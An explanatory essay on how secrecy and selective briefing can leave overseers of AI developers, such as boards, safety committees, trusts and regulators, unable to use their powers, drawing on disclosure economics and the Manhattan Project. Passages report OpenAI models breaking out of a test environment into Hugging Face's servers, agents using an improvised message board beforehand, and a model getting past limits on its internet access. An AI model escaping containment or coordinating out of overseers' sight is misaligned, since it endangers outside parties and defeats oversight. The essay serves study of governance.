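# How secrecy and control of information can sideline an AI developer's overseers

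## What overseers can do and what they need to know

Several bodies oversee the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. A safety committee may have the power to hold back a model, and regulators and legislatures can investigate the company or change the rules it works under. An overseer is any person or body with formal power to question, block or dismiss the people who run a project. Most overseers have no source of information of their own and learn about the project from the people who run it. If those people don't disclose a model, a test result or an accident, the overseer keeps its formal powers but doesn't use them, because it doesn't know there is a reason to.

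The problem is much older than AI. Congress funded the first atomic bombs while most of its members did not know what the money was for, and the directors of the bank Wells Fargo learned late how many employees it had dismissed for faking customer accounts. AI developers add to the problem because they can use a product heavily inside the company before any outsider has heard of it.

### The overseers and their powers

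A company's usual overseer is its board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have each placed another body above the board.

At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit. It controls the business, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders). The current terms date from an October 2025 restructuring. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and can even stop the company from releasing a model, including one that the company's own risk thresholds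 would allow.

Anthropic has a trust whose members hold no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, a special class of stock lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The filing also provides for a founders' share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, on which the trust has no vote. The trust's power is therefore large but indirect, because it can replace directors who could stop a model but cannot stop one itself. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board. But in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out that by early October 2026 one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty, which left three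 directors on each side, and that the chief executive breaks ties.

The trustees also advise management on major decisions, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's outside lawyers described a firmer right in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023): the trustees receive advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business. This right does not obviously cover what management does without asking the board.

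Outside evaluators have the least formal power. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, cannot block anything at Anthropic, but it can examine the company's work and publish its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's, which makes METR an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer. In return for this access, the developer usually keeps a redaction right, the power to remove information from the evaluator's report before publication.

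Regulators can compel a company to disclose information, though often only once something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The California memorandum provides for some disclosure in advance. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's shares or a move of headquarters, but this requirement does not cover a new model with alarming abilities. Senior people from the company also make themselves available to the attorney general's office every quarter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG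 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a similar right to advance notice of significant governance changes.

A legislature has the widest powers of all, since it can summon witnesses and rewrite the law, and it stands furthest from the laboratory.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a precise way to describe a power that its holder cannot use. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model has a principal (say, a board) and an agent (its management). Several projects are possible, at least one of them bad for the board and at least one bad for management, and at the outset neither side can tell the projects apart. With effort, the board learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and management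 does so with probability *e*. The board's favourite project is worth *B* to it. Management's favourite is worth only α*B* to the board on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests agree. If the board holds the right to decide, its expected payoff is

$$U_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where the last term is the cost to the board of informing itself. The first term covers the case in which the board knows enough to pick its own favourite. In the middle term the board knows nothing, management knows everything, and the board accepts what management proposes. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is the sensible thing to do: the proposal is worth something to the board, while a blind choice might be a disaster. Management therefore gets its way with probability (1 − *E*)*e* without any right to decide. Let *E*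 fall towards zero and management decides whenever it knows anything at all. The board's legal position has not changed by a comma.

Overload and urgency both lower *E*. So can management, which in the model chooses which of its findings to pass on, and Aghion and Tirole found that it may pass on less precisely because the board can overrule it, if their interests diverge enough. This is an awkward result for anyone who hopes to fix oversight by adding vetoes, because a stronger veto gives management a stronger reason to keep quiet. (How far a wary board can see through a selective report is the subject of a separate family of disclosure models.)

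In the model, no project goes ahead until the board chooses one, so even an uninformed board at least knows it has a choice to make. In a real company, management makes most decisions without asking first, and the overseer steps in if it objects. An overseer that never hears of a decision can't object to it, or even approve it as a formality.

### One decision in four stages

Unlike a public release, a company's decision to start using a new model internally does not automatically become known. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. They expect the strongest systems to be used this way first, and some perhaps never to be released, because a company whose models speed up its own research gains on its rivals and has reason not to show them how.

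A safety committee may not have the right to forbid such use. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a review by a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, noted that OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" for its committee's approval right. The group also found that of OpenAI's two published safety frameworks, the one that carries legal penalties in California mostly concerns models deployed externally.

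**Learning that the model exists.** Developers have good reason to tell few people about a new model, because they need to keep it secret from spies and competitors. They usually compartmentalize the project, giving each person only the information judged necessary for their task. Under this need-to-know rule, seniority alone does not give someone access. Someone has to admit each person to the secret, or "read them in". If that decision belongs to a manager who sees no task for the committee until release, the committee will not hear of the model before then.

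OpenAI's arrangements leave a gap if management withholds information. The chair of its Safety and Security Committee may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives whatever safety information that board receives. If management tells the board nothing, the chair is entitled to nothing under that clause. The nonprofit can also request access to staff and research, and its own view of what it reasonably needs prevails in a dispute, but it has to know what to ask about.

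A developer can restrict who uses a powerful internal model and still keep its overseers informed. Stix and colleagues recommend both tight limits on who may use such a model, possibly with security clearances, and a dedicated board to supervise its use. But the reasons given for restricting users might also be used to keep information from overseers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group might seize power with advanced AI, warns that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on grounds of security or productivity. An overseer without access has no way to check whether those reasons are honest.

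**Learning the test results.** A committee that knows about the model still needs its capability results, which are findings from tests, internal use or incidents about what the model can do. Management can withhold a result entirely or brief selectively, choosing true but incomplete information to share. For example, managers might report that a model refused every request for help with a weapon, but omit that it twice got past the limits on its internet access. The briefing would be accurate, and the committee would probably approve.

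There is some evidence of how a committee acts when it has a model to review. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had held up a model. He recalled no pushback. But these models were already on their way to the committee for review. Not For Private Gain observed that it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes from test environments that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

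Late disclosure can leave overseers too little time to understand what they are given. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before they get involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. A committee that receives four hundred pages of test results the evening before a vote is in the same position. If the results arrive after staff have worked with the model for two months, the committee must decide whether to interrupt work that now depends on the model, rather than whether to start that work.

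Overseers can lack staff and expertise as well as time. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Specialists can also have difficulty interpreting what they are shown. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusually deep access reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments build technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive, which would help at this stage but not at the two before it.

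**Showing others the evidence.** An overseer who objects will often have to convince someone else, such as the full board, a court, investors or the public. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the listener can verify at once, from soft information, which the listener can only treat as a suggestion. Secrecy rules turn hard information into soft information by preventing listeners from checking it. METR was free to state its broadest conclusions about risk at Anthropic and to disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outside readers must still take METR's word for its conclusions. Similarly, a board that dismisses a chief executive on grounds it cannot disclose depends on staff and investors to take its word.

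### Why an overseer does not know

An overseer can end up ignorant in three quite different ways, which look the same from its side of the table.

Concealment is deliberate when someone withholds information because the overseer might act on it. Showing that the overseer didn't know is not enough to prove this without evidence of intent, such as an instruction to leave out a result or a false answer to a direct question.

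Secrecy can also sideline overseers even when that isn't its purpose. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But a rule written to keep such information from thieves will also keep it from trustees, unless the rule makes an exception for them.

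Sometimes management does not know either. Axios reported that an OpenAI team saw AI agents using an improvised message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and that on-call staff who later traced an alert to the same activity decided that the test could continue. OpenAI conceded afterwards that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In cases like this, only a few engineers know the facts and they have not grasped what they mean, so nobody has a finished result to hide. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it had placed its review under the safety committee's oversight, but the damage was already public.

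The remedy depends on why the overseer lacks information. If managers are concealing it, the overseer needs an information right, which is an enforceable claim to see documents, attend meetings or question staff without management's consent. Company directors already have a version of this right in law. When secrecy serves an honest purpose, it may be enough to brief the overseer in confidence. If nobody wrote the report the overseer needs, a right of access won't help, and the remedy is better monitoring. Motives can also be mixed, since a manager can sincerely fear leaks and also be glad that the committee will not ask.

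Five questions help to sort one case from another:

1. **Who decided what the overseer saw?** It may have been the chief executive, a security officer, or a rule that nobody thought to apply to overseers.
2. **What was missing?** An overseer who did not know that a programme existed was in a different position from one who knew of it and lacked a number.
3. **What reason did anyone give?** A reason on record from the time counts for more than one supplied after the scandal.
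4. **What could the overseer have done?** If it had no power to stop the project, or would have approved it anyway, the secrecy changed less than it seems.
5. **How did the information come out?** Some overseers asked, and others had to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or an accident. Where it took an accident, there may be similar cases that nobody has discovered.

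## How selective information changes an overseer's decision

A board that hears only true statements can still form a false belief if those statements were selected. The size of its error depends largely on what it knows about the selection, and a small example with invented numbers shows roughly how large the error can be.

### Ten tests, five results

A board has to decide whether to approve a new AI system for use. Before seeing any evidence, the board thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is unsafe. The company then runs ten independent tests. A safe system fails each test with probability 0.1, and an unsafe one with probability 0.4. This system fails four of the ten.

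The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each pass multiplies them by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. A board that sees all ten results therefore arrives at

$$0.25 \times 4^4 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 5.6$$

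or a probability of about 85%.

Now let management show the board five passes and not mention the other tests. A trusting board takes the five for all the evidence there is. Its odds fall to 0.25 × (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.033, which is about 3%. Every result it saw was genuine, and it is now more confident than before the briefing in a system that is probably unsafe. (Wells Fargo's managers gave its directors a count of dismissals with much the same defect.)

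A warier board sees the same five passes but knows that the company ran ten tests and that management picked the five best results. All it can conclude is that the number of failures, *F*, was no more than five. Nearly every safe system does that well, but so do most unsafe ones:

$$0.25 \times \frac{P(F \le 5 \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(F \le 5 \mid \text{safe})} \approx 0.25 \times \frac{0.834}{0.9999} \approx 0.21$$

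This comes to about 17%, so the briefing has barely moved the wary board from where it started.

Whether the difference changes the decision depends on how much risk the board accepts. If the limit is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, the trusting board approves it and the wary board refuses it, as it would have done with no briefing. If the limit is 50%, both boards approve a system that they would have refused on the full results. Knowing that the other five tests exist protects a board from false reassurance and lets it ask for the results, but doesn't reveal the bad news in them.

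Who picks the results also matters. If the wary board draws five of the ten results at random, the most likely draw is two failures and three passes, which puts the probability that the system is unsafe at 54%. The board will draw at least two failures about 74% of the time. So a board that only has time to read half the results loses much less by reading a random half than by letting management choose.

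Real tests are more complicated than this example. A system that fails one hacking test will probably fail the next, so four related failures would be weaker evidence than they are here, and nobody knows in advance how often an unsafe system fails. Different numbers would widen or narrow the gap between the boards, but it is hard to find any that would make the trusting board's approach a good idea.

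### Why silence should count as bad news

In the example, management could show only five results. Without that limit, the wary board does far better. Management will want to show all six passes, and the board knows that management would have shown a seventh if there had been one. The board therefore concludes that the four results it wasn't shown were failures, and arrives at 85%.

Economists call this argument unraveling. A manager with excellent results discloses them, because otherwise the board will assume they are average. That lowers the average of the undisclosed results, so a manager with merely good results now has a reason to disclose too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level until only managers with the worst results have nothing to gain from disclosing, and the board can infer that a manager who stays silent is one of them.

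Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave the argument a general form, which he credited in essence to the economist Sanford Grossman. A salesman has *N* pieces of data about a product of unknown quality θ. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law forbids false advertising. The salesman earns more when the buyer buys more. The buyer cannot commit to ignoring a relevant report, and he considers the salesman's motives when he reads one. Milgrom also had in mind a regulated firm and its regulator as an application.

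The proof is short. Call the full data *x* and the salesman's report *r*(*x*). The salesman could always have shown everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would:

$$E[\theta \mid x] \le E[\theta \mid r(x)] \quad \text{for every } x$$

But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. Averaged over all the data the salesman might have had, both sides of the inequality equal the buyer's original estimate, E[θ]. If the right-hand side were ever larger, its average would be larger too, so the two sides must always be equal. The salesman therefore conceals nothing that would change the buyer's estimate.

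This result is encouraging for overseers, but it depends on a strong assumption. As Milgrom pointed out, the buyer must be able to verify both each piece of data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". In the ten-test example, the buyer must know that ten tests were run.

Overload can stop the unraveling even when the buyer knows how many pieces of data exist. In a variant of the model, the buyer can absorb only *k* of the *N* pieces. Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* best and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The wary board is in the buyer's position when it sees five passes. It can assume that the missing five results are no better than a pass, but that is true of every possible result, so the board learns nothing about them.

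Secrecy does further damage by giving a company an innocent explanation for its silence. A company that guards its results from rivals and thieves will withhold good ones too, so nobody can infer much when it says nothing. This explanation justifies withholding results from the public much more than from a board, whose members already have a duty of confidentiality. A manager who withholds a result from the board on competitive grounds is implying that the directors would leak it.

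Unraveling also requires the committee to be willing to refuse a model because of results it has not seen, even when managers can truthfully object that every result it has seen was fine.

### When there may be nothing to disclose

Managers also withhold information whose release would not help a rival or otherwise change the company's future earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. Later economists mostly took up the theory that outsiders do not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

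A simplified version with one test shows how well this works. Let the test be infallible, and let the board think that management has run it with probability *p*. Management announces a pass and keeps quiet about a failure. If it has not run the test, it has nothing to announce. Starting from the same 20%, a board that hears nothing should put the probability that the system is unsafe at

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,(1-p)}$$

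If the board is certain that the test took place, silence proves that the system is unsafe. If the board thinks the test took place with probability *p* = 0.9, silence implies a 71% chance that the system is unsafe. That chance falls to 33% at *p* = 0.5 and 22% at *p* = 0.1, so at low *p* a manager can conceal a disastrous result while barely raising the board's suspicion.

The same thing happens to a board that sees five passes and doesn't know how many tests were run. If it thinks that five and ten tests are equally likely, and that management always shows the best five, its estimate is about 13%, between the trusting board's 3% and the wary board's 17%. Milgrom mentioned this case, in which the buyer cannot verify *N*, as a promising way to model concealment, but did not explore it.

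Dye's problem is likely to be worst with a new kind of AI model, because even a well-informed director may not know whether anyone has tested for a particular ability, or whether such a test exists. With a new car, by contrast, an outside specialist could probably guess which tests the maker has run.

A sceptical board can still learn a good deal. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who gathers information in secret but has only limited ability to misreport it, and finds that a maximally sceptical receiver learns everything the sender has discovered. But a manager who suspects that a test will go badly can decline to run it, and then has no result to hide. The board can guard against this by deciding, before anyone has results, which tests the company must run. In the formula, this pushes *p* towards 1.

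### Managers who have something to lose

Disclosure models treat the overseer as a customer deciding how much to buy. But a board can also advise its chief executive or dismiss him, and both powers affect what he wants the board to know.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2003) models the conflict between those two jobs. A company is considering an unusual project, such as entering a new market. The manager has private information about the company's circumstances, while the directors understand the wider industry, so their advice improves if he shares what he knows. He owns part of the company, so he profits from good advice. But his information also helps the directors judge his ability more accurately, and they will replace him if their estimate falls below what they expect of a successor.

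The manager does not know his own ability, and the directors will keep him if they learn nothing more about it. A more accurate judgement of him can therefore only put his job at risk. If they monitor him closely, he may decide that better advice isn't worth that risk and tell them nothing. Adams and Ferreira concluded that a board can sometimes serve shareholders better by committing to monitor less, because the manager will then share information. They call such a board management-friendly. In the version of the model published in 2007, the manager fears losing control over decisions rather than his job, and the conclusion still holds.

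In this model, the directors cannot pay the manager to share his information, because no contract can require him to do so. One reason Adams and Ferreira gave is that directors with little time may not know what information they need unless management guides them, especially on non-routine matters.

The case for friendliness is weaker for a safety committee than for an ordinary board. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the manager's information is about things like access to distribution channels, and sharing it hurts him only because it helps the board assess him more accurately. A manager who wants to go ahead with an AI model, however, has a reason to hide a test result that would lead the committee to stop it, no matter how gentle the committee is about his performance. The committee may also have no advice that he wants. Adams and Ferreira found that splitting a board into one part that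 advises and another that monitors, as in several European countries, removes the manager's dilemma, and that more independence need not then do harm. But the monitoring part presumably still needs a source of information.

A chief executive can also make the board's information less precise without withholding any of it. *Information control, career concerns, and corporate governance* (Song and Thakor, 2006) models a chief executive who proposes projects to a board that screens them, and who controls how precise the board's information is. Because both sides worry about their reputations, the board leans towards approving projects in an economic upturn and rejecting them in a downturn, and the chief executive sometimes makes the board's information less precise. She sometimes also prefers a less able board, but only in an upturn.

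Managers can blur information without withholding any document, for example by telling a committee that a model "performed broadly in line with expectations on hacking tasks". That statement may be true and may cover every test, but it leaves the committee believing whatever it believed before. This helps a manager whose project the committee already likes.

New technology makes blurring easier. Gregor and Michaeli (2022), in *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency*, modelled a chief executive who collects information about a project and then decides whether to propose it to the board. They assumed that the chief executive controls the properties of that information only when the project explores a new technology, business concept or market. A bank that opens another branch can compare it with hundreds of earlier ones, whereas the first company to train a model of a given strength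 decides for itself what to measure.

### What disclosure costs

*Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) argues that owners can rationally want less information than they could have, even when reporting is free. In every model discussed so far, by contrast, more information seems to benefit whoever receives it.

Their owners hire a chief executive of unknown ability. Ability has an average of zero and a precision of τ, which is high if chief executives are much alike. The owners choose the precision *q* of a later report, *s*, on how good their chief executive is. When the report arrives, they revise their estimate of ability to

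$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{q}{q+\tau}\, s$$

so a precise report moves them a long way and a vague one hardly moves them. Take τ = 1 and a bad report of −2, and suppose that replacing the chief executive is worth the trouble only if the estimate falls below −1.2. With *q* = 4 the estimate is −1.6, and the owners dismiss him. With *q* = 1 it is −1, and he stays.

The owners like precision because it improves their decisions. The chief executive dislikes it because it makes his job and future pay depend more on the report, and he wants higher pay to accept that risk. The owners weigh the better decisions against the higher pay. *Transparency and Corporate Governance* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2007), an earlier version of this work, fitted the model to large listed US companies and found that the best level of precision was finite, and that more disclosure beyond that level lowers profits.

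A more precise report also encourages manipulation. The chief executive can spend effort on making the report look better, using anything from convenient timing to fraud. In equilibrium, the owners correctly guess how much he exaggerates and subtract it. He still exaggerates because they would subtract the same amount even if he didn't. The more weight they put on the report, the more he gains from inflating it, as long as he does not become more averse to risk as he gets richer. Sometimes the manipulation itself is harmful, as when he boosts this year's orders with secret rebates.

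Penalties for manipulation work if they are severe enough to stop it. Milder ones can backfire, because the chief executive keeps manipulating and also wants compensation for the risk of punishment. In a worked example by Hermalin and Weisbach, the amount the owners pay rises with the severity of the penalty and then falls, so they do best with either no penalty or one that stops the manipulation entirely. This suggests that small fines could also backfire in rules on what AI developers must report.

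Letting outsiders see a chief executive's decisions as well as their results can also backfire. Other things being equal, he prefers the riskiest project available if outsiders can observe his choice, because its outcome depends so much on luck that it reveals little about him. He prefers the safest project if his choice is hidden.

These are serious arguments for limiting disclosure, but they do not justify the briefing in the ten-test example. For one thing, the best level of precision in the model is the one that maximizes the owners' profits. The model leaves out harm to anyone outside the company, so an overseer responsible for public safety would want more disclosure than shareholders would choose.

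Before there are any results to report, the owners in Hermalin and Weisbach's model also decide how much they will hear by choosing which of several dimensions of performance the company must report. With ten dimensions, they have 1,023 possible selections. Five tests picked in advance are as informative as five drawn at random, which led the board to 54% on the most likely draw. Management picked its five after seeing the results, so its report misled the board in a way that an equally long report on tests picked in advance would not have.

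### What happened when regulators added outsiders

A natural remedy for a captive board is to add directors from outside the company. Researchers have trouble measuring whether this works, because a company already in difficulty may change its board, which makes the difficulty look like a result of the change.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided this problem by using a change in the law. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required fully independent audit committees, and new stock-exchange rules required a majority of independent directors on the board. Some companies already complied, but others had to add outsiders whether they were doing well or badly, which makes their later performance a fairer test. Their performance improved where information about the company was easy to acquire and worsened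 where it was hard to acquire.

In an earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) gave details and sizes, which may differ from the published ones. The sample covered 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005, and 36% of them did not yet comply with the act in 2000. The draft measured the cost of information by how many stock analysts followed a company, how wrong their earnings forecasts were, and how much they disagreed with each other. On average, extra outsiders made no difference. The average hid two opposite effects, shown here for an increase of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors:

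| | Return on assets | Tobin's Q (market value relative to the book value of assets) |
|---|---|---|
| Information cheap | up 1.6 percentage points | up 11% |
| Information expensive | down 2.2 percentage points | down 17.8% |

An AI developer with secret models is among the companies that outsiders find hardest to learn about, so this evidence suggests that adding a few independent directors and changing nothing else would do little good. But the study measured financial performance, so a director who blocked a profitable but dangerous product would count as a failure. Also, managers of a company that analysts find hard to predict don't necessarily withhold information from the board.

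Armstrong and colleagues, in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, found signs that companies can alter their transparency to suit what a particular board needs. If so, outside directors might be able to make information easier to get by insisting on it. The two findings can both be true if some boards insist and others do not, or if management has most of the power in some companies, but neither study shows which explanation is right.

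### Whether a board can know too much

*Accountability Processes in Boardrooms* (Brennan, Kirwan and Redmond, 2016) argues that the information gap between managers and directors is a necessary condition for an effective board rather than a defect. Managers know the business first-hand, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning they could not write it down. Directors learn about the business second-hand, from papers and presentations, so they ask questions. To answer, managers have to spell out judgements they would otherwise leave unstated.

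In a 2017 article for Board Agenda, the same writers argued more bluntly that directors who knew everything the managers knew would contribute little, because they could answer every important question themselves. They called this the "information asymmetry paradox", but conceded that some governance failures happen because someone deliberately withholds information from the board.

This is partly right. Explaining a plan to an intelligent outsider can expose a flaw in it. No practical reform would give part-time directors an engineer's feel for a model, and a board that tried to acquire it would have little time for anything else.

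But the argument is a conceptual model, and Brennan and colleagues did not test it against how boards perform. The closest evidence, from Duchin and colleagues, points the other way, at least for large gaps, because outsiders did worse where information was harder to get. Every company in the sample had some gap, so this finding does not refute the claim that one is necessary, but it is a reason not to expect a wider gap to make a board better.

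Ignorance prompts questions, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, even a fully informed board may want a different project from management's. Two people with the same facts can disagree about how much risk to take. A safety committee that knew every test result would still have reason to ask management why it wants to go ahead.

"Tacit knowledge" is also a poor description of what selective briefing leaves out. A board paper can state explicitly, in one line, that the company ran ten tests and the system failed four. Leaving that line out does not lead directors to ask better questions, because directors who have never heard of the tests have no reason to ask about them.

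Written standards do not always catch selective reporting. In *How much should boards know?*, Brennan and Redmond (2013) pointed to the UK corporate governance code, which made the chairman responsible for seeing that directors receive "accurate, timely and clear information". A clear one-page report of five genuine passes, delivered a week before the meeting, would meet that standard even if it left out other results.

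## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and some people now propose it as a model for developing advanced AI. The US Army took the work over from civilian scientists in mid-1942. In September the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, gave charge of it to General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had been running the army's construction programme. By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the bomb's development. Many of their employees learned what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

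Groves had several overseers. The president could end the project, Congress could refuse to pay for it, and a Senate committee could investigate it. Secrecy affected some of them more than others. President Franklin Roosevelt knew about the bomb from the beginning, but most members of Congress learned of it when the public did, in August 1945. Harry Truman agreed as a senator not to ask about the project, then inherited it when he became president, less than four months before the first bomb was used.

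### Groves's rule and his security staff

The civilian scientists had already compartmentalized their research, and Groves extended the practice to almost everything the project did. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, part of an official US history of counterintelligence, sets out the rules. Everyone could learn only what they needed for their job, and staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Managers divided up factory blueprints so that nobody with one part could see much of the whole, and they split orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide what the materials were for. At a uranium plant in Tennessee, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

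The project had three main sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Badge colour showed roughly how much a person knew. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes red and blue badges for construction workers and junior technical staff, who knew only their own tasks. Senior scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew the goal was an atomic bomb.

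At Los Alamos, a white badge also admitted its holder to lectures by the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, on the project's progress and unsolved problems. Oppenheimer insisted that the scientists could not solve the hardest problems without these weekly colloquia. He set out the laboratory's policy on sharing information in a June 1943 memo, which the historian Alex Wellerstein has published. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein calls it an attempt at a middle ground between the full exchange most scientists preferred and the strict division Groves wanted.

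This openness did not extend outside the laboratory. In the same month, Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. They named the people who could exchange it and excluded production reactors, weapons and timetables. To discuss the most sensitive permitted subjects, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and according to the museum's account, he was the only person who knew about the entire project.

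Groves made sure that the project's security staff worked for him. In an ordinary army project, they might have given his superiors a second source of information. Major John Lansdale ran a counterintelligence group for the project from inside the War Department's intelligence staff. He had each of the army's regional commands choose an officer to report directly to him, bypassing the regional commander and intelligence chief. Lansdale in turn reported to Groves. When the War Department decided to break up its domestic counterintelligence work at the start of 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into his own organisation and made Lansdale his special assistant.

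By then the project had eleven branch intelligence offices across the country, whose field teams sent regular written reports to project headquarters. Groves used those reports to prepare his briefings for the committees above him. The committees could therefore learn about a security failure, but usually from Groves, who was responsible for the project's security.

Groves could also overrule the security staff when a rule threatened the bomb. In June 1943 an army investigator reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him absolutely essential to the project. Four years later Groves wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. The decision looks sound in retrospect. But no overseer outside the project had a comparable power to waive a security rule when it threatened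 oversight.

### The overseers who knew

Some popular accounts say Groves kept the secret from the president, but at least one of them also suggests that the president knew about the project. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, a magazine profile of Groves's biographer Stanley Goldberg, wrote that Groves kept the secret from the president, Congress and his own wife. The same article says that on Groves's first day in the job, the official responsible refused to give his supplies the highest priority until Groves said he would have to tell the president that the official disagreed with him about the most important project of the war.

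Roosevelt had approved the project, and in a March 1942 note to Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime scientific research, he demanded "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein writes that officials came to read this as a mandate to conceal even that a secret project existed. Roosevelt also appointed a policy group to advise him, made up of Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, the army chief General George Marshall, Bush, and the chemist James Conant. In June 1942 the group recommended greatly expanding the work, and Roosevelt agreed.

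The Military Policy Committee, on which Bush (or Conant in his place) sat with a general and an admiral, supervised the project more closely. According to Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, the committee planned the project's military policy, and Groves sat with it as the officer who carried out its policies. The committee was a more capable overseer than most company boards because Bush had supervised the research before the army arrived and could judge whether a technical report was scientifically plausible without depending on Groves.

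Even these overseers could not keep the reports they received. Marshall and Stimson delivered them to Roosevelt by hand, and the papers then went back to Groves, so that only one set existed. This made it hard for Roosevelt to compare a report with the last one or ask someone else to check it. Roosevelt also may not have followed the schedule closely. Groves recalled years later that in December 1944 Roosevelt asked whether the bomb could be ready for use against Germany, which was by then impossible. Neither Groves nor Stimson mentioned the question in notes made at the time, so the recollection is weak evidence. At most, it suggests that Roosevelt had the information available but hadn't absorbed all of it.

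### Two billion dollars

Groves held that nobody should have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position", and he applied this to members of Congress. This was easy while the project could run on money Congress had already given the War Department. But by early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, and they decided that a few legislators would have to know. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

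On 18 February 1944 they went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House. Stimson outlined the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely power, and Marshall described its place in the plan for winning the war. The House leaders pledged their full support and promised to find a way to handle the money in committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators heard the same briefing in June, with the War Department's budget officer standing in for Marshall.

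Other members learned less, and some of them learned it only after complaining:

| When | Who in Congress | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| February 1944 | Speaker Rayburn and House leaders John McCormack and Joseph Martin | The bomb's purpose, likely power and estimated total cost |
| June 1944 | Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges | The same |
| Before February 1945, in closed sessions | The House subcommittee on military appropriations | That a secret project explained the size of certain requests |
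| February 1945, in closed session | The House subcommittee on deficiencies | That the project had cost $1.2 billion so far |
| May 1945 | Five members of the House Appropriations Committee | What they saw on a two-day guided visit to the Tennessee works |

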